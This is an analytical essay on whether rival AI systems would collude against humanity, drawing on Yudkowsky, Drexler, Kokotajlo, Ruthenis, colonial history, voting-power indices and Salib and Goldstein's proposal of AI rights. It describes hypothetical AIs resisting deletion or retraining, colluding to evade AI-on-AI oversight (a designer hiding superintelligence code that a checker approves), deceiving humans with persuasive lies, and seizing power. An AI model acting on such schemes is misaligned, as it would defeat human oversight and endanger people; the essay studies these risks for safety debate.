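Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known statement of the pessimist reply in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than forty reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In point 34, he imagined a world containing humanity and twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) with different goals. He wrote that the obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

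He claimed there that the superintelligences would cooperate and that humans could not take part in their agreements because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Some readers doubted that the AIs would cooperate. One argued that if two AIs want to remake the universe in incompatible ways, each one's gain is the other's loss, and any alliance between them is temporary. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the AIs would still have much in common as long as humans could shut them both down. If they failed to cooperate, both might end up with nothing, whereas if they defeated the humans together and then tossed a coin for the universe, each would have an even chance of getting all of it. The critic agreed that they might form such an alliance but saw no reason to expect that one in particular, since an AI could just as well join the humans against the other AI.

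That is a fair reply, so the second claim is the important one. An AI choosing between a human ally and an AI ally will prefer the one whose promises it can rely on. According to Yudkowsky, AIs can rely on each other's promises because they can examine each other's code.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this would help. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who cannot make binding promises both defect and get 1 point each. Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing, and each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate with me".

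The rule looks circular, because each program needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. If it is possible to prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it is possible to prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the proof exists, so both programs find it and get 3 each. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so the careful program defects and avoids being cheated. Foresight Institute cites research by Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs open to inspection might cooperate in situations where theorists would normally expect them not to.

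A human who plays against such a program cannot read its code, so she has to guess whether to cooperate or defect. An AI therefore gains no more from her by writing itself a trustworthy program than by seeming trustworthy. During a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one of Yudkowsky's supporters described how humans might be excluded from agreements between AIs. An AI discovers a technology that could destroy all its rivals and all humans. It has bound itself never to use such a technology against anyone who can confirm this promise by inspecting its code and show that they have made the same one. Other AIs may meet these conditions, but humans do not.

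This would weaken both of Grace's safeguards. In the earlier example of twenty AIs, each AI gained 0.4 units from a raid on the humans, but without a clear dividing line it faced an expected loss of 0.56 from being robbed next. AIs that have verifiably promised never to rob each other do not face that danger, so each can keep its 0.4. The AI that proposes the raid also risks less, because it can read the others' code first and avoid approaching any AI that would report it. Blurring the line between humans and AIs would not help much, because the ability to check promises would create a new line.

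However, the new line might not neatly separate humans from AIs. An AI two generations old may be no more able than a human to check the newest AI's code. It would then have good reason to resist a rule that protects only those who can. Yudkowsky's example avoids this problem by assuming that all twenty AIs are superintelligent.

His second claim also proves less than it seems to, because humans could benefit from an agreement they cannot verify, as a child benefits from a trust fund that a court supervises. In Grace's account of law, the victim of a theft does not have to read anyone's code, because other members of the majority enforce the rule. The difficulty is explaining why AIs would want to protect humans this way when their own safety no longer depends on it.

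In point 35, Yudkowsky said that setting AIs against each other would stop working once they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He thought any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. Even if the designer doesn't know what the checker wants, it can commit to share half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, provided the checker can verify the commitment.

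For readers who distrust such reasoning, he offered a version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. The checker can see that the new AI will divide the universe between the two existing AIs, but humans can't. The new AI resembles Dai's joint AI, except that the designer creates it alone and the checker only has to approve it. The scheme needs no goodwill or previous contact between the designer and the checker, so it would be hard to prevent by keeping them apart. But the example assumes that both AIs want as much of the universe as they can get, and that humans will build whatever the checker approves.

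### The case for voluntary cooperation

Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* starts from much the same forecast about AIs but reaches a hopeful conclusion. It describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems that none could solve alone. The book argues that civilisation serves human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary dealings, which leave each party better off by its own standards. It proposes bringing AIs into this arrangement as they appear, instead of designing a single AI with the right values.

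Under such an arrangement, according to the book, nobody needs to worry about what the AIs want, because an AI that seeks more resources is harmless if it can get them only through deals that others accept. As long as each AI is a small part of the whole, it has a reason to uphold this rule, since the rule lets it draw on everyone else's efforts. All the players would come to expect one another to deal voluntarily, and that expectation would help keep the peace.

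The book draws on the United States Constitution for more than checks and balances. The framers gave officials only the power their jobs required, and they accepted slow government to avoid tyranny. They aimed to prevent the worst outcomes and left improvements to later generations. Similarly, Foresight Institute wants to preserve a world of many powers until later intelligences, human or artificial, can design something better. It blames human cruelty to animals on the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species, and points out that humans have a chance to set up boundaries with AIs in advance.

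The proposal welcomes Yudkowsky's claim that AIs will cooperate, and responds more directly to his claim about code. Foresight Institute suggests that people could use their own AI agents, with code open to inspection. If Alice and Bob agree to exchange work, Bob's agent can release his part when Alice's arrives, and each of them can have an AI assistant read the other's agent beforehand. Humans would not need to understand the code themselves, but they would need an assistant that is on their side and at least roughly as capable as the AIs it examines. This is another form of the hope for one aligned AI. Foresight Institute also warns that AIs might "out-cooperate" humans by making binding commitments that humans can't match.

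### Unequal partners

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, responded to both Foresight Institute and Yudkowsky in July 2022. He expected the truth to lie between their views but could not tell which was closer, which he called "a fairly scary uncertainty". He thought AIs would have better tools for cooperation than humans, and so would probably cooperate more with each other than with humans. They might exchange pieces of neural network instead of words, or agree in seconds on a price that people would need days of correspondence to settle. He wondered whether AIs used to such speed would refuse to deal with a human who missed a deadline by five seconds.

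He gave several examples of groups that differ in how well they can cooperate, including house cats. Foragers and farmers probably disagree about whether a wandering sheep belongs to anyone before somebody kills it, and the farmers can organise more soldiers to support their view. Kindergarten children could in principle unite to demand more cookies, but their teachers belong to large organisations and can draw on a century of other teachers' experience with children. The children have a year to learn how teachers behave before they leave.

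The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, cooperate better than their neighbours in one respect. They can negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue, and doctors believe them because the community expels members who start lawsuits. But they have given up forming groups of more than a few hundred people and having professional leaders, so they struggle to keep a style of medical care suited to communities of a hundred while the doctors around them join large bureaucracies. McCluskey noted that they are thriving in North America but could not sustain their culture in Europe, and he considered their situation fairly tenuous.

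The Amish also show that the word "voluntary" does not settle every dispute. Some communities object to bright colours on their buggies, while governments want them to display orange safety triangles. Whether the requirement violates anyone's freedom depends on whether the road is private or shared. AIs and humans would face many such questions, and McCluskey saw nothing in the principle that would make AIs settle them in the humans' favour, or follow the principle at all.

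These examples mostly support the claim that groups that cooperate better will exclude weaker ones from their decisions. None of the examples depends on reading code, so humans with perfect verification tools might still be outmatched. But the stronger group in these examples never sets out to destroy the weaker one. The Amish do well because the society around them protects them by law and has little reason to interfere, except over matters such as buggies.

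McCluskey was less certain that AIs would act as one. An AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula, and it might deceive others about what code it is running. He thought AIs of roughly human ability were unlikely to cooperate so closely, because evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans and developers will probably not select AIs for anything comparable. He therefore expected a delay of unknown length before AIs adopted something close to shared goals, though he wasn't sure how the delay would help humans. Humans might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into the shared goals, but he found this hard to analyse and it left him "quite nervous".

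He rejected Foresight Institute's suggestion that AIs with a single shared goal would repeat the failures of Soviet planning. Companies that pay staff in shares come close to having one goal, and they trust employees to decide how to pursue it. If he is right, merged AIs would not be so inefficient that a diverse society could outcompete them.

Merging could even help humans if the AIs' goals were partly right. A commenter in a later debate imagined one AI that wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another that wants to preserve them and increase it. They would naturally compromise by preserving humans and leaving that capacity unchanged, which is better than what either AI would do alone. McCluskey considered the extreme case of an enormous number of AIs with equal bargaining power, each holding human values with random mistakes. The mistakes would cancel and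 the AIs would agree on what humans want, but he thought it wildly optimistic to expect the mistakes to be mostly unrelated.

### Whether many AIs must collude

In a 2019 technical report and again in 2022, Eric Drexler argued that AIs would not inevitably cooperate against humans. He reasoned that collusion depends on circumstances, and that people who build AI systems can choose those circumstances. He restated this case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025).

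| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few must take part | Many must take part |
| Defectors | The plot succeeds without them | One defector ruins it |
| Histories and goals | They are similar | They are different or opposed |
| Communication | Any AI can talk to any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | They are repeated and visible | Each is made once, and others see little of it |
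| Knowledge of the situation | Everybody shares it | The AIs lack it |

Drexler claimed only that some arrangements of AIs avoid collusion, so examples of arrangements that don't avoid it do not refute him. He thought that dismissing the whole approach would require something close to a theorem that sufficiently intelligent AIs always collude. Yudkowsky has no such theorem, and in point 35 he wrote only that such AIs could "probably" behave as one agent.

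However, the argument offers little support for a balance of power. Drexler had in mind question-answering AIs whose builders decide what they know and whom they can talk to. AIs that own property and hold a share of the world's power would talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and understand their situation. In the example of twenty AIs, a raid could succeed with only twelve. AIs in a balance of power might have very different goals, but almost everything else in the table would favour collusion.

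AIs also need some of those conditions to enforce a law. Grace's majority can punish a thief only if its members see the theft, tell each other about it and expect to meet the thief again. If Drexler's methods kept AIs apart, they would find it hard to work together either to rob humans or to protect them. Humans would have to rely on controlling the AIs, as he intended, rather than on the AIs restraining each other.

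Yudkowsky replied to Drexler in 2022 that if twenty entities much cleverer than humans can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think humans can make them defect. He added that the AIs' goals can be almost entirely different, because AIs with almost any two goals can gain something by avoiding a fight. He accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler proposed using them to design and build defences, so that stronger AIs could later plan whatever they liked "but with limited effect".

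McCluskey had already considered the 2019 version of Drexler's proposal. He thought its burdens were manageable, but that typical software developers would not accept them unless worry about collusion became widespread. He gave the proposal a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

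## 2019 to 2023: the comparison with colonial powers and the peoples between them

Yudkowsky described superintelligences that read each other's code, and Dai described AIs that merge. No AI could do either in 2019. In a comment that year under *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AIs would not need such abilities to shut humans out, because human powers that distrusted each other had often shut out weaker peoples.

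Kokotajlo wrote that a tiger that kills one member of a band of hunters must be baffled when all the others attack, since the victim is already dead and they are risking their lives for nothing. Hunters who destroy a farming village are just as surprised when mounted soldiers arrive from villages they never touched. European states fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagined a Native American who reasoned like Hanson and advised his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the law that kept the peace among Europeans. He thought this adviser "would have been disastrously wrong".

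One of his examples was the Boxer Rebellion, in which a Chinese movement attacked foreigners and besieged their diplomats in Beijing in 1900. Eight powers, including Russia and Japan, sent a joint army. Four years later Russia and Japan went to war with each other, largely on Chinese soil, while China stayed neutral.

This comparison is harder for optimists to dismiss than a forecast that AI systems will merge, because the European states did maintain a balance of power. They kept their separate goals, armed against each other and often combined against whichever was strongest. They also shared a body of law, but European lawyers of the nineteenth century generally held that it fully protected only nations they called civilised, which gave everyone an obvious line between those nations and other peoples.

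Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, asked how a few hundred Europeans could conquer empires of millions while fighting one another. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, on an expedition that Spanish law forbade. The Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. The Spanish later betrayed these allies by breaking their treaties with them. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 men, and the Spaniards fought a civil war among themselves before they had finished crushing Inca resistance.

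Cortés's most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, had their own long quarrel with the Aztecs and used him as much as he used them. In return for their support, they kept a favoured status that other native peoples lacked, but Spain still governed them.

Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian and that three conquests prove nothing about AI. Critics objected that epidemics had weakened the Aztecs and Incas. He first conceded that such conquests might be possible only in a time of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from plague or civil war.

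He was most puzzled that the Spaniards could split the locals into factions and ally with some against the rest, while no local ruler managed to do the same to the Spaniards. Kokotajlo put this down partly to the Europeans' experience of conquest and diplomacy. Beyond that, he could only suppose that they were "united in the ways that mattered", which doesn't explain why the locals couldn't divide them.

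### A tribe between two nations

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, offered a fuller answer in 2023. He imagined a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. The tribe knows the land, so the tribesman offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and to lure the other into a trap, in return for protection and a share of the prosperity.

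The nation considers this offer in good faith. Before its next meeting with the tribe, its diplomats meet their rivals many times to negotiate over the territory and other matters. In one of these meetings, a diplomat gains an advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the other side. The rivals become more suspicious, so a trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer loses some of its value. After several such exchanges, both nations know roughly what the tribe has been planning. The rival nation can now make a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could propose, because the two nations can trade concessions on matters the tribe has never heard of. Although they still hate each other, the two nations reach a deal at the tribe's expense.

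According to Ruthenis, the strong combine against the weak because they talk to each other more often and understand each other more quickly. Each round of talks gives the participants another chance to protect their interests, and after many rounds the agreement suits only them. He saw the same pattern among oligarchs who fear one another but jointly exploit a country, and among ruthless executives who close ranks against outsiders. AIs could have an extreme version of this advantage over humans. If two AIs exchange one offer a second, they can exchange 86,400 in the day that humans take to answer the first.

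Ruthenis also thought that superintelligences might coordinate without talking. He expected them to arrive at the same best methods of reasoning, so that each could predict the others by consulting its own thinking. Humans would be like the third of three suspects whom the police question separately before they can agree on an alibi. The first two are old friends, and each can guess what story the other will tell. Neither knows the third suspect well, so his story differs from theirs and sounds like a lie, although the friends never meant to harm him. Ruthenis thought it likely that superintelligences would reason alike in this way, but his conclusion did not depend on it.

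Frequent talks do not always produce an agreement. European governments exchanged telegrams day and night in July 1914 and still went to war. Ruthenis's argument is better at explaining whom an agreement will favour than at showing that one is likely.

Kokotajlo had already considered what would happen if the AIs did fight each other. In a June 2022 comment on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a forum page about an essay by Hanson, he imagined all the AIs but one joining the humans to defeat that one. The winners would then have to decide whom to turn on next. He argued that because AIs would be gaining power quickly, humans would soon be more of a burden than a help to their own side, and that an AI could fight more freely if it did not have to avoid killing bystanders. He also thought AIs would find it easier to win human support with persuasive lies than with real concessions,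 so he expected each faction to have human dupes until the AIs settled their conflict.

In Grace's terms, the dividing line between humans and AIs would be so obvious that few AIs need fear being the next victim.

### Children and sociopaths

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later described the same danger without a historical comparison. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans to a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The children benefit from the sociopaths' division into warring factions, and they use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to work only until the sociopaths can seize the chest.

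Yudkowsky and Soares aimed the comparison at some researchers' hope of having AIs solve the alignment problem while other AIs watch them for cheating. They liken this to asking the sociopaths to perform a ritual that will make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. The sociopaths' factions have most reason to combine when the ritual is almost complete, because that is their last chance. A reward for informers has to compete with a share of everything the children own, and once the sociopaths can take it all, the reward is only part of what they could have anyway.

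Children have in fact reigned over quarrelling nobles, with mixed results. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, at the age of four. During the revolts known as the Fronde, between 1648 and 1653, great nobles fought both his government and each other, but he kept his throne. Edward V of England inherited his throne in 1483, at twelve. His uncle took it within three months, and the boy disappeared. Louis had his mother and a capable chief minister to rule for him, and the rebel nobles mostly wanted to control the royal government, which they could hardly do without a king. Rivals may protect a weak ruler for as long as they need his title. For rival AIs to protect humans in the same way, they would have to need something from humans that they could not seize.

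### Poland and Africa

In the eighteenth century, Poland-Lithuania was a large state between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Russia and Austria had fought Prussia in the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763. When Russia then won a series of victories over the Ottoman Empire, Austria threatened to intervene. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia give up some of its Ottoman gains and take Polish land instead, while Prussia and Austria took enough Polish land to match Russia's share. In 1772, in the First Partition, the three powers avoided a war and preserved the balance of power among themselves by annexing about 30 per cent of Poland's territory.

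The Poles then tried to play one neighbour off against another. In 1790 they signed a defensive alliance with Prussia, which was at odds with Russia. When Russia invaded Poland in 1792, Prussia refused to send troops. In 1793 Prussia joined Russia in the Second Partition and took Danzig, a port it had long wanted. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the remainder in 1795, and two years later they secretly agreed to suppress the name of the Polish kingdom for ever.

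Poland's fate fits Kokotajlo's comparison but is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's explanation, because it suggests that the strong may exclude a weak party that understands them well. The Poles could talk to all three neighbours. Their diplomats spoke French like everyone else's, and their king was a former lover of Catherine the Great, who ruled Russia. But they lacked an army strong enough to deter partition, partly because a single member of their parliament had for generations been able to block its decisions.

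Africa fits Ruthenis's explanation better. Fourteen powers met at the Berlin Conference between November 1884 and February 1885 to agree rules for trade and expansion there. No African ruler took part. The conference's General Act required any power that claimed new territory on the African coast to notify the other signatories, and to maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights (effective occupation). European governments drew most of Africa's borders later, in treaties between pairs of powers. By 1914 Europeans ruled about nine-tenths of the continent.

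Rivalry among the powers did nothing to protect most Africans and probably hastened the conquest. A government that left a territory alone risked seeing a rival take it, so it had reason to move first, even where it expected little profit. Rival AIs might have the same reason to seize human land, power stations or computers.

Ethiopia was an exception. In 1889 its ruler, Menelik II, signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy's help in dealing with other countries, while the Italian text obliged him to do so. Much as in Ruthenis's story, Italy told the other powers, but not Menelik, that Ethiopia was now its protectorate. He found out when European governments declined to deal with him directly. But Menelik had been buying modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. Italy then recognised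 Ethiopia's independence.

### Why Siam survived

Siam, now Thailand, had British territory to the west and south and French territory to the east. It kept its independence, though neither power was willing to fight for it. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France demanded the land east of the Mekong. King Chulalongkorn hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to accept the French terms, and he did.

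In January 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. They made this agreement without consulting Siam, as Ruthenis would predict, but it happened to protect the country. Siam kept its central provinces, though by 1909 it had given up Laos and western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain.

They did so because each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that central Siam is worth 20 units, so each power would gain 10 by dividing it equally. Garrisons and the risk of war along a common border would reduce that gain by 8, leaving 2. Each power already gains 4 from trade with an independent Siam, so both do better by leaving it alone. If the border reduced the gain by only 3, division would be worth 7 to each power, and they would divide Siam.

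Poland had also been a buffer between its neighbours, but in 1772 their immediate danger was a war over the Ottoman lands, and dividing Poland reduced it. Britain and France could reduce the danger of war by leaving Siam between them. Siam's government also did more than Poland's to make annexation unnecessary. A treaty of 1855 had capped its duties on British imports at 3 per cent and exempted British subjects from its courts, and other powers soon obtained similar terms, so foreign merchants already had most of what conquest would have given them. Chulalongkorn built a central administration that could carry out what he agreed to. His general adviser, the Belgian lawyer Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, understood European diplomacy but worked for neither Britain nor France.

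Ethiopia survived by making conquest difficult, and Siam by serving as a buffer between colonial powers and giving up territory it could not defend. Humans could hope for Siam's position only if rival AIs found it difficult or risky to deal with each other directly. If AIs can verify each other's promises, as Yudkowsky expects, a common border causes them little trouble and they have no use for a buffer. The better AIs become at keeping peace among themselves, the less protection humans would get from being a buffer.

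### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference is that humans build AIs, whereas the Aztecs did not build the Spaniards. In the 2022 discussion of Hanson's essay, Kokotajlo included horses among the groups that humans ganged up on. A sceptic who sided with Hanson answered that horses had not built humans, and that humans had not started out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. The sceptic accepted that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans.

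Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs that make invasion impossible. Europeans arrive in 1500, and the Atlanteans hire and buy them as craftsmen, servants and slaves. Atlantean law allows people to use European technology but forbids them to understand it, just as humans might use AIs' inventions without being able to contribute to new ones. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run the whole economy, including its research. Kokotajlo found it very hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though every European had come to work for them.

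His story assumes that the Europeans would stick together. Something similar happened in Egypt, whose sultans bought enslaved boys, mostly Turkic, and trained them as soldiers called Mamluks. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed the new sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. They had trained together, lived in their own barracks and had closer ties to one another than to Egyptian society. This supports Kokotajlo's doubt that servants will stay loyal just because they began as servants. It also supports Grace's advice to avoid a sharp boundary, since the Mamluks lived apart from the people they came to rule. Copies of a single AI system might have even closer ties to one another than the Mamluks did.

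People building AIs can also choose what they build, whereas tribes could not choose their colonisers' goals. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a huge advantage, but only if humans use it to align AIs or limit their abilities. He thought people might be able to train AIs to coordinate badly, for instance by rewarding them heavily for defecting on one another, though he did not expect this to happen by default.

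Other differences mean the comparison understates the danger to humans. Some peoples could learn the colonial powers' methods. Japan, which had to accept unequal treaties in the 1850s, industrialised, became Britain's ally in 1902 and defeated Russia in 1905, becoming one of the powers itself. Humans could not do the same if AIs improved faster than people could learn from them. Colonial powers also needed native labour and taxes, and some of their own citizens campaigned against abuses, whereas AIs might need no human labour and feel no sympathy for humans. Poland regained its independence in 1918, after all three of the empires that had divided it collapsed in the same war, but AIs might never collapse together.

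### When a small member can tip the balance

Poland, Siam and Ruthenis's tribe hoped the strong would need them. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure, now called the Shapley–Shubik index, of how often a group needs each of its members. They had committees and legislatures in mind, but the index can be applied to any group in which a coalition with more than half the power wins.

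If members join a coalition one at a time, the member that raises the total above half is pivotal, because it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

Suppose that AI A holds 49 per cent of the power, AI B holds 45 and humans hold 6. Three members can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
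|---|---|---|
| A, B, humans | 49, 94, 100 | B |
| A, humans, B | 49, 55, 100 | Humans |
| B, A, humans | 45, 94, 100 | A |
| B, humans, A | 45, 51, 100 | Humans |
| Humans, A, B | 6, 55, 100 | A |
| Humans, B, A | 6, 51, 100 | B |

Each member is pivotal in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third. Humans have as much influence as an AI eight times as strong, because no member has a majority alone and any two have one together.

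If three AIs hold 32 per cent of power each and humans hold 4, humans are never pivotal. To be pivotal, they would have to join a coalition that held more than 46 per cent but no more than 50, and the AIs can only form coalitions of 32, 64 or 96. Each AI is pivotal in 8 of the 24 possible orders. The humans' index is zero, although their share of power has fallen only from 6 per cent to 4.

A fourth AI would restore human influence. If four AIs hold 24 per cent each and humans hold 4, two AIs have 48, and humans can raise them to 52. Humans are pivotal whenever they join third of five, so all five members have an index of one fifth. With five AIs at 19.2 per cent each, the human index is zero again. Human influence depends on whether the AIs can split into sides so even that 4 per cent decides between them, so it does not steadily rise or fall as AIs are added. A small change in one AI's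 strength can end it, as in the first example, where A needs only 2 more points to win alone.

The Haudenosaunee, also known as the Iroquois, held something like the human position in that example for about half a century. In 1701 they made treaties with both the French and the English in North America, and each empire then gave them gifts to keep them from joining the other. This arrangement ended when Britain defeated France, and the Haudenosaunee lost much of their influence even though they were no weaker themselves. France gave up Canada in 1763, and by then the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back the gifts to native nations.

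Ruthenis's argument could undermine even the case of 49, 45 and 6. Shapley and Shubik gave all six joining orders equal weight, as if every coalition were equally easy to form. If the two AIs talk to each other constantly and to humans only now and then, they will usually have settled matters before humans join. If humans join last 90 per cent of the time and the other four orders share the remaining 10 per cent equally, human influence falls from 33 per cent to 5, because humans are pivotal in two of those four. If they always join last, their influence is zero, even though all three members are as strong as before.

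A committee vote also differs from a war because a coalition with 51 per cent of the votes is certain to win, while one with 51 per cent of the power might have only about a 51 per cent chance. Suppose that a war between the two AIs would destroy 20 units out of 100, and that humans would join B in return for a tenth of what is left. B would have a 51 per cent chance of getting 72 units, an expected value of about 37 units, which is less than the 45 it already has. If B instead helps A rob the humans, and the robbery destroys 1 of their 6 units, each AI gains 2.5 and B ends with 47.5.

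| B's choice | What B can expect |
|---|---|
| Join the humans against A | About 37 |
| Keep the peace and leave the humans alone | 45 |
| Join A against the humans | 47.5 |

Humans could improve these odds by making robbers suffer heavier losses, as Menelik did, or by negotiating through an AI that could follow the rivals' talks as they happened. That AI would have to be as independent of both rivals as Chulalongkorn's Belgian adviser was of Britain and France.

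## 2024 to 2025: property and contract rights as protection for humans

When Prussia abandoned its Polish ally in 1792, no court could enforce the alliance. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want ordinary courts to govern dealings between humans and AIs, starting while courts can still penalize an AI for breaking an agreement. Goldstein (2024) announced their article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) published the final version in the *Virginia Law Review*.

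They propose that capable AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can almost everywhere. They argue that an AI without rights has nothing to lose, which makes it dangerous to humans. This argument does not rely on any claim that AIs can suffer.

### Why both sides would attack

The argument covers misaligned AIs that can predict how humans will respond to them and might either win or lose a war against humans. Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the argument leaves out weaker AIs because their owners can simply switch them off, and stronger ones because they have little to fear from a war.

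Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete it or change its goals. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can achieve nothing after its deletion, so it has a strong reason to resist. It can also expect governments to help the company, so escaping from the company is not enough and it has to disable humans in general. Humans can foresee this and have the same reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein assign invented values to the four possible results.

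| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The argument depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size, and it assumes that war destroys a great deal and that attacking is easier than defending.

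Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also considered a law that forbids companies to delete an AI or rewrite its goals but lets them use it for their own purposes. In their example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500, which is better than a war, and the humans who exploit it get 3,500, which is better than leaving it alone. But if a surprise attack brought the winner 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the law would keep the peace, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, humans would need more than 3,000 to keep the bargain, and there would not be enough for both. Since everything the AI gains under such a law comes at humans' expense, humans would always be tempted to repeal it, and the AI would know that.

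### Many small bargains

The two sides could not rely on a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war would leave no judge to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract under which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computer time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each party gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their promises. Without contract law, each would do better to take what the other provides and give nothing back, so they would not trade. If the victim can sue, cheating brings a payoff of only 2 after legal costs, so both keep their promises.

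A war happens once, but the parties can trade repeatedly. If every bargain earns each side 3, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 bargains, more than either could have gained from a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this sum ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They think that including it would generally just mean that more bargains are needed. It matters more than that, because even an endless series of bargains has a finite value if each is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. With these figures, the value exceeds 5,000 only if that fraction is below 0.06 per cent, which is about 20 per cent a year with one bargain a day. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. Even a perfectly patient AI would do better to attack at once if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance each year that humans would repeal its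 rights and leave it with nothing.

Contract rights make peace possible in this model, but they do not remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. Suppose long-term trade is worth 10,000 to each side. Cooperating is then the better choice if the chance of the other side attacking is below 83 per cent. If trade is worth only 5,100, the limit falls to 9 per cent.

Filan asked Salib whether AIs and humans who trade repeatedly could rely on reputation instead of law. Salib agreed that much of today's economy relies on reputation, but thought it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other often. Under present law, a company that emptied its AI's digital wallet would only be taking its own money.

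The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Trade doesn't rule out war, though, as Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914.

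The model treats the AIs as a single player, so no other AI comes to the humans' defence. This is its most important feature for the question of a balance of power. Salib and Goldstein think treating the AIs this way might be accurate at first, since copies of one system with the same goals could act together. Humans are safe in the model because they are worth trading with and can still fight, and because human courts can still enforce contracts. We can learn little from it about a world where only AIs are strong enough to enforce anything.

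### When one side is growing stronger

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies the same relationship using a model of war developed by the political scientist James Fearon. Both sides in the model know that fighting destroys things they could have divided between them, so the puzzle is why they ever fight.

In an invented example of the model, humans and AIs are in dispute over resources worth 100 units. The AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. Humans can expect 60 from fighting and the AIs 20, so both prefer any settlement that gives humans between 60 and 80. But if the AIs wrongly believe their chance is 70 per cent, they will demand at least 60 for themselves, and no settlement will satisfy both sides. Goldstein thinks such errors are especially likely with AI, because people find it hard to measure what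 AI systems can do and nobody has fought such a war before.

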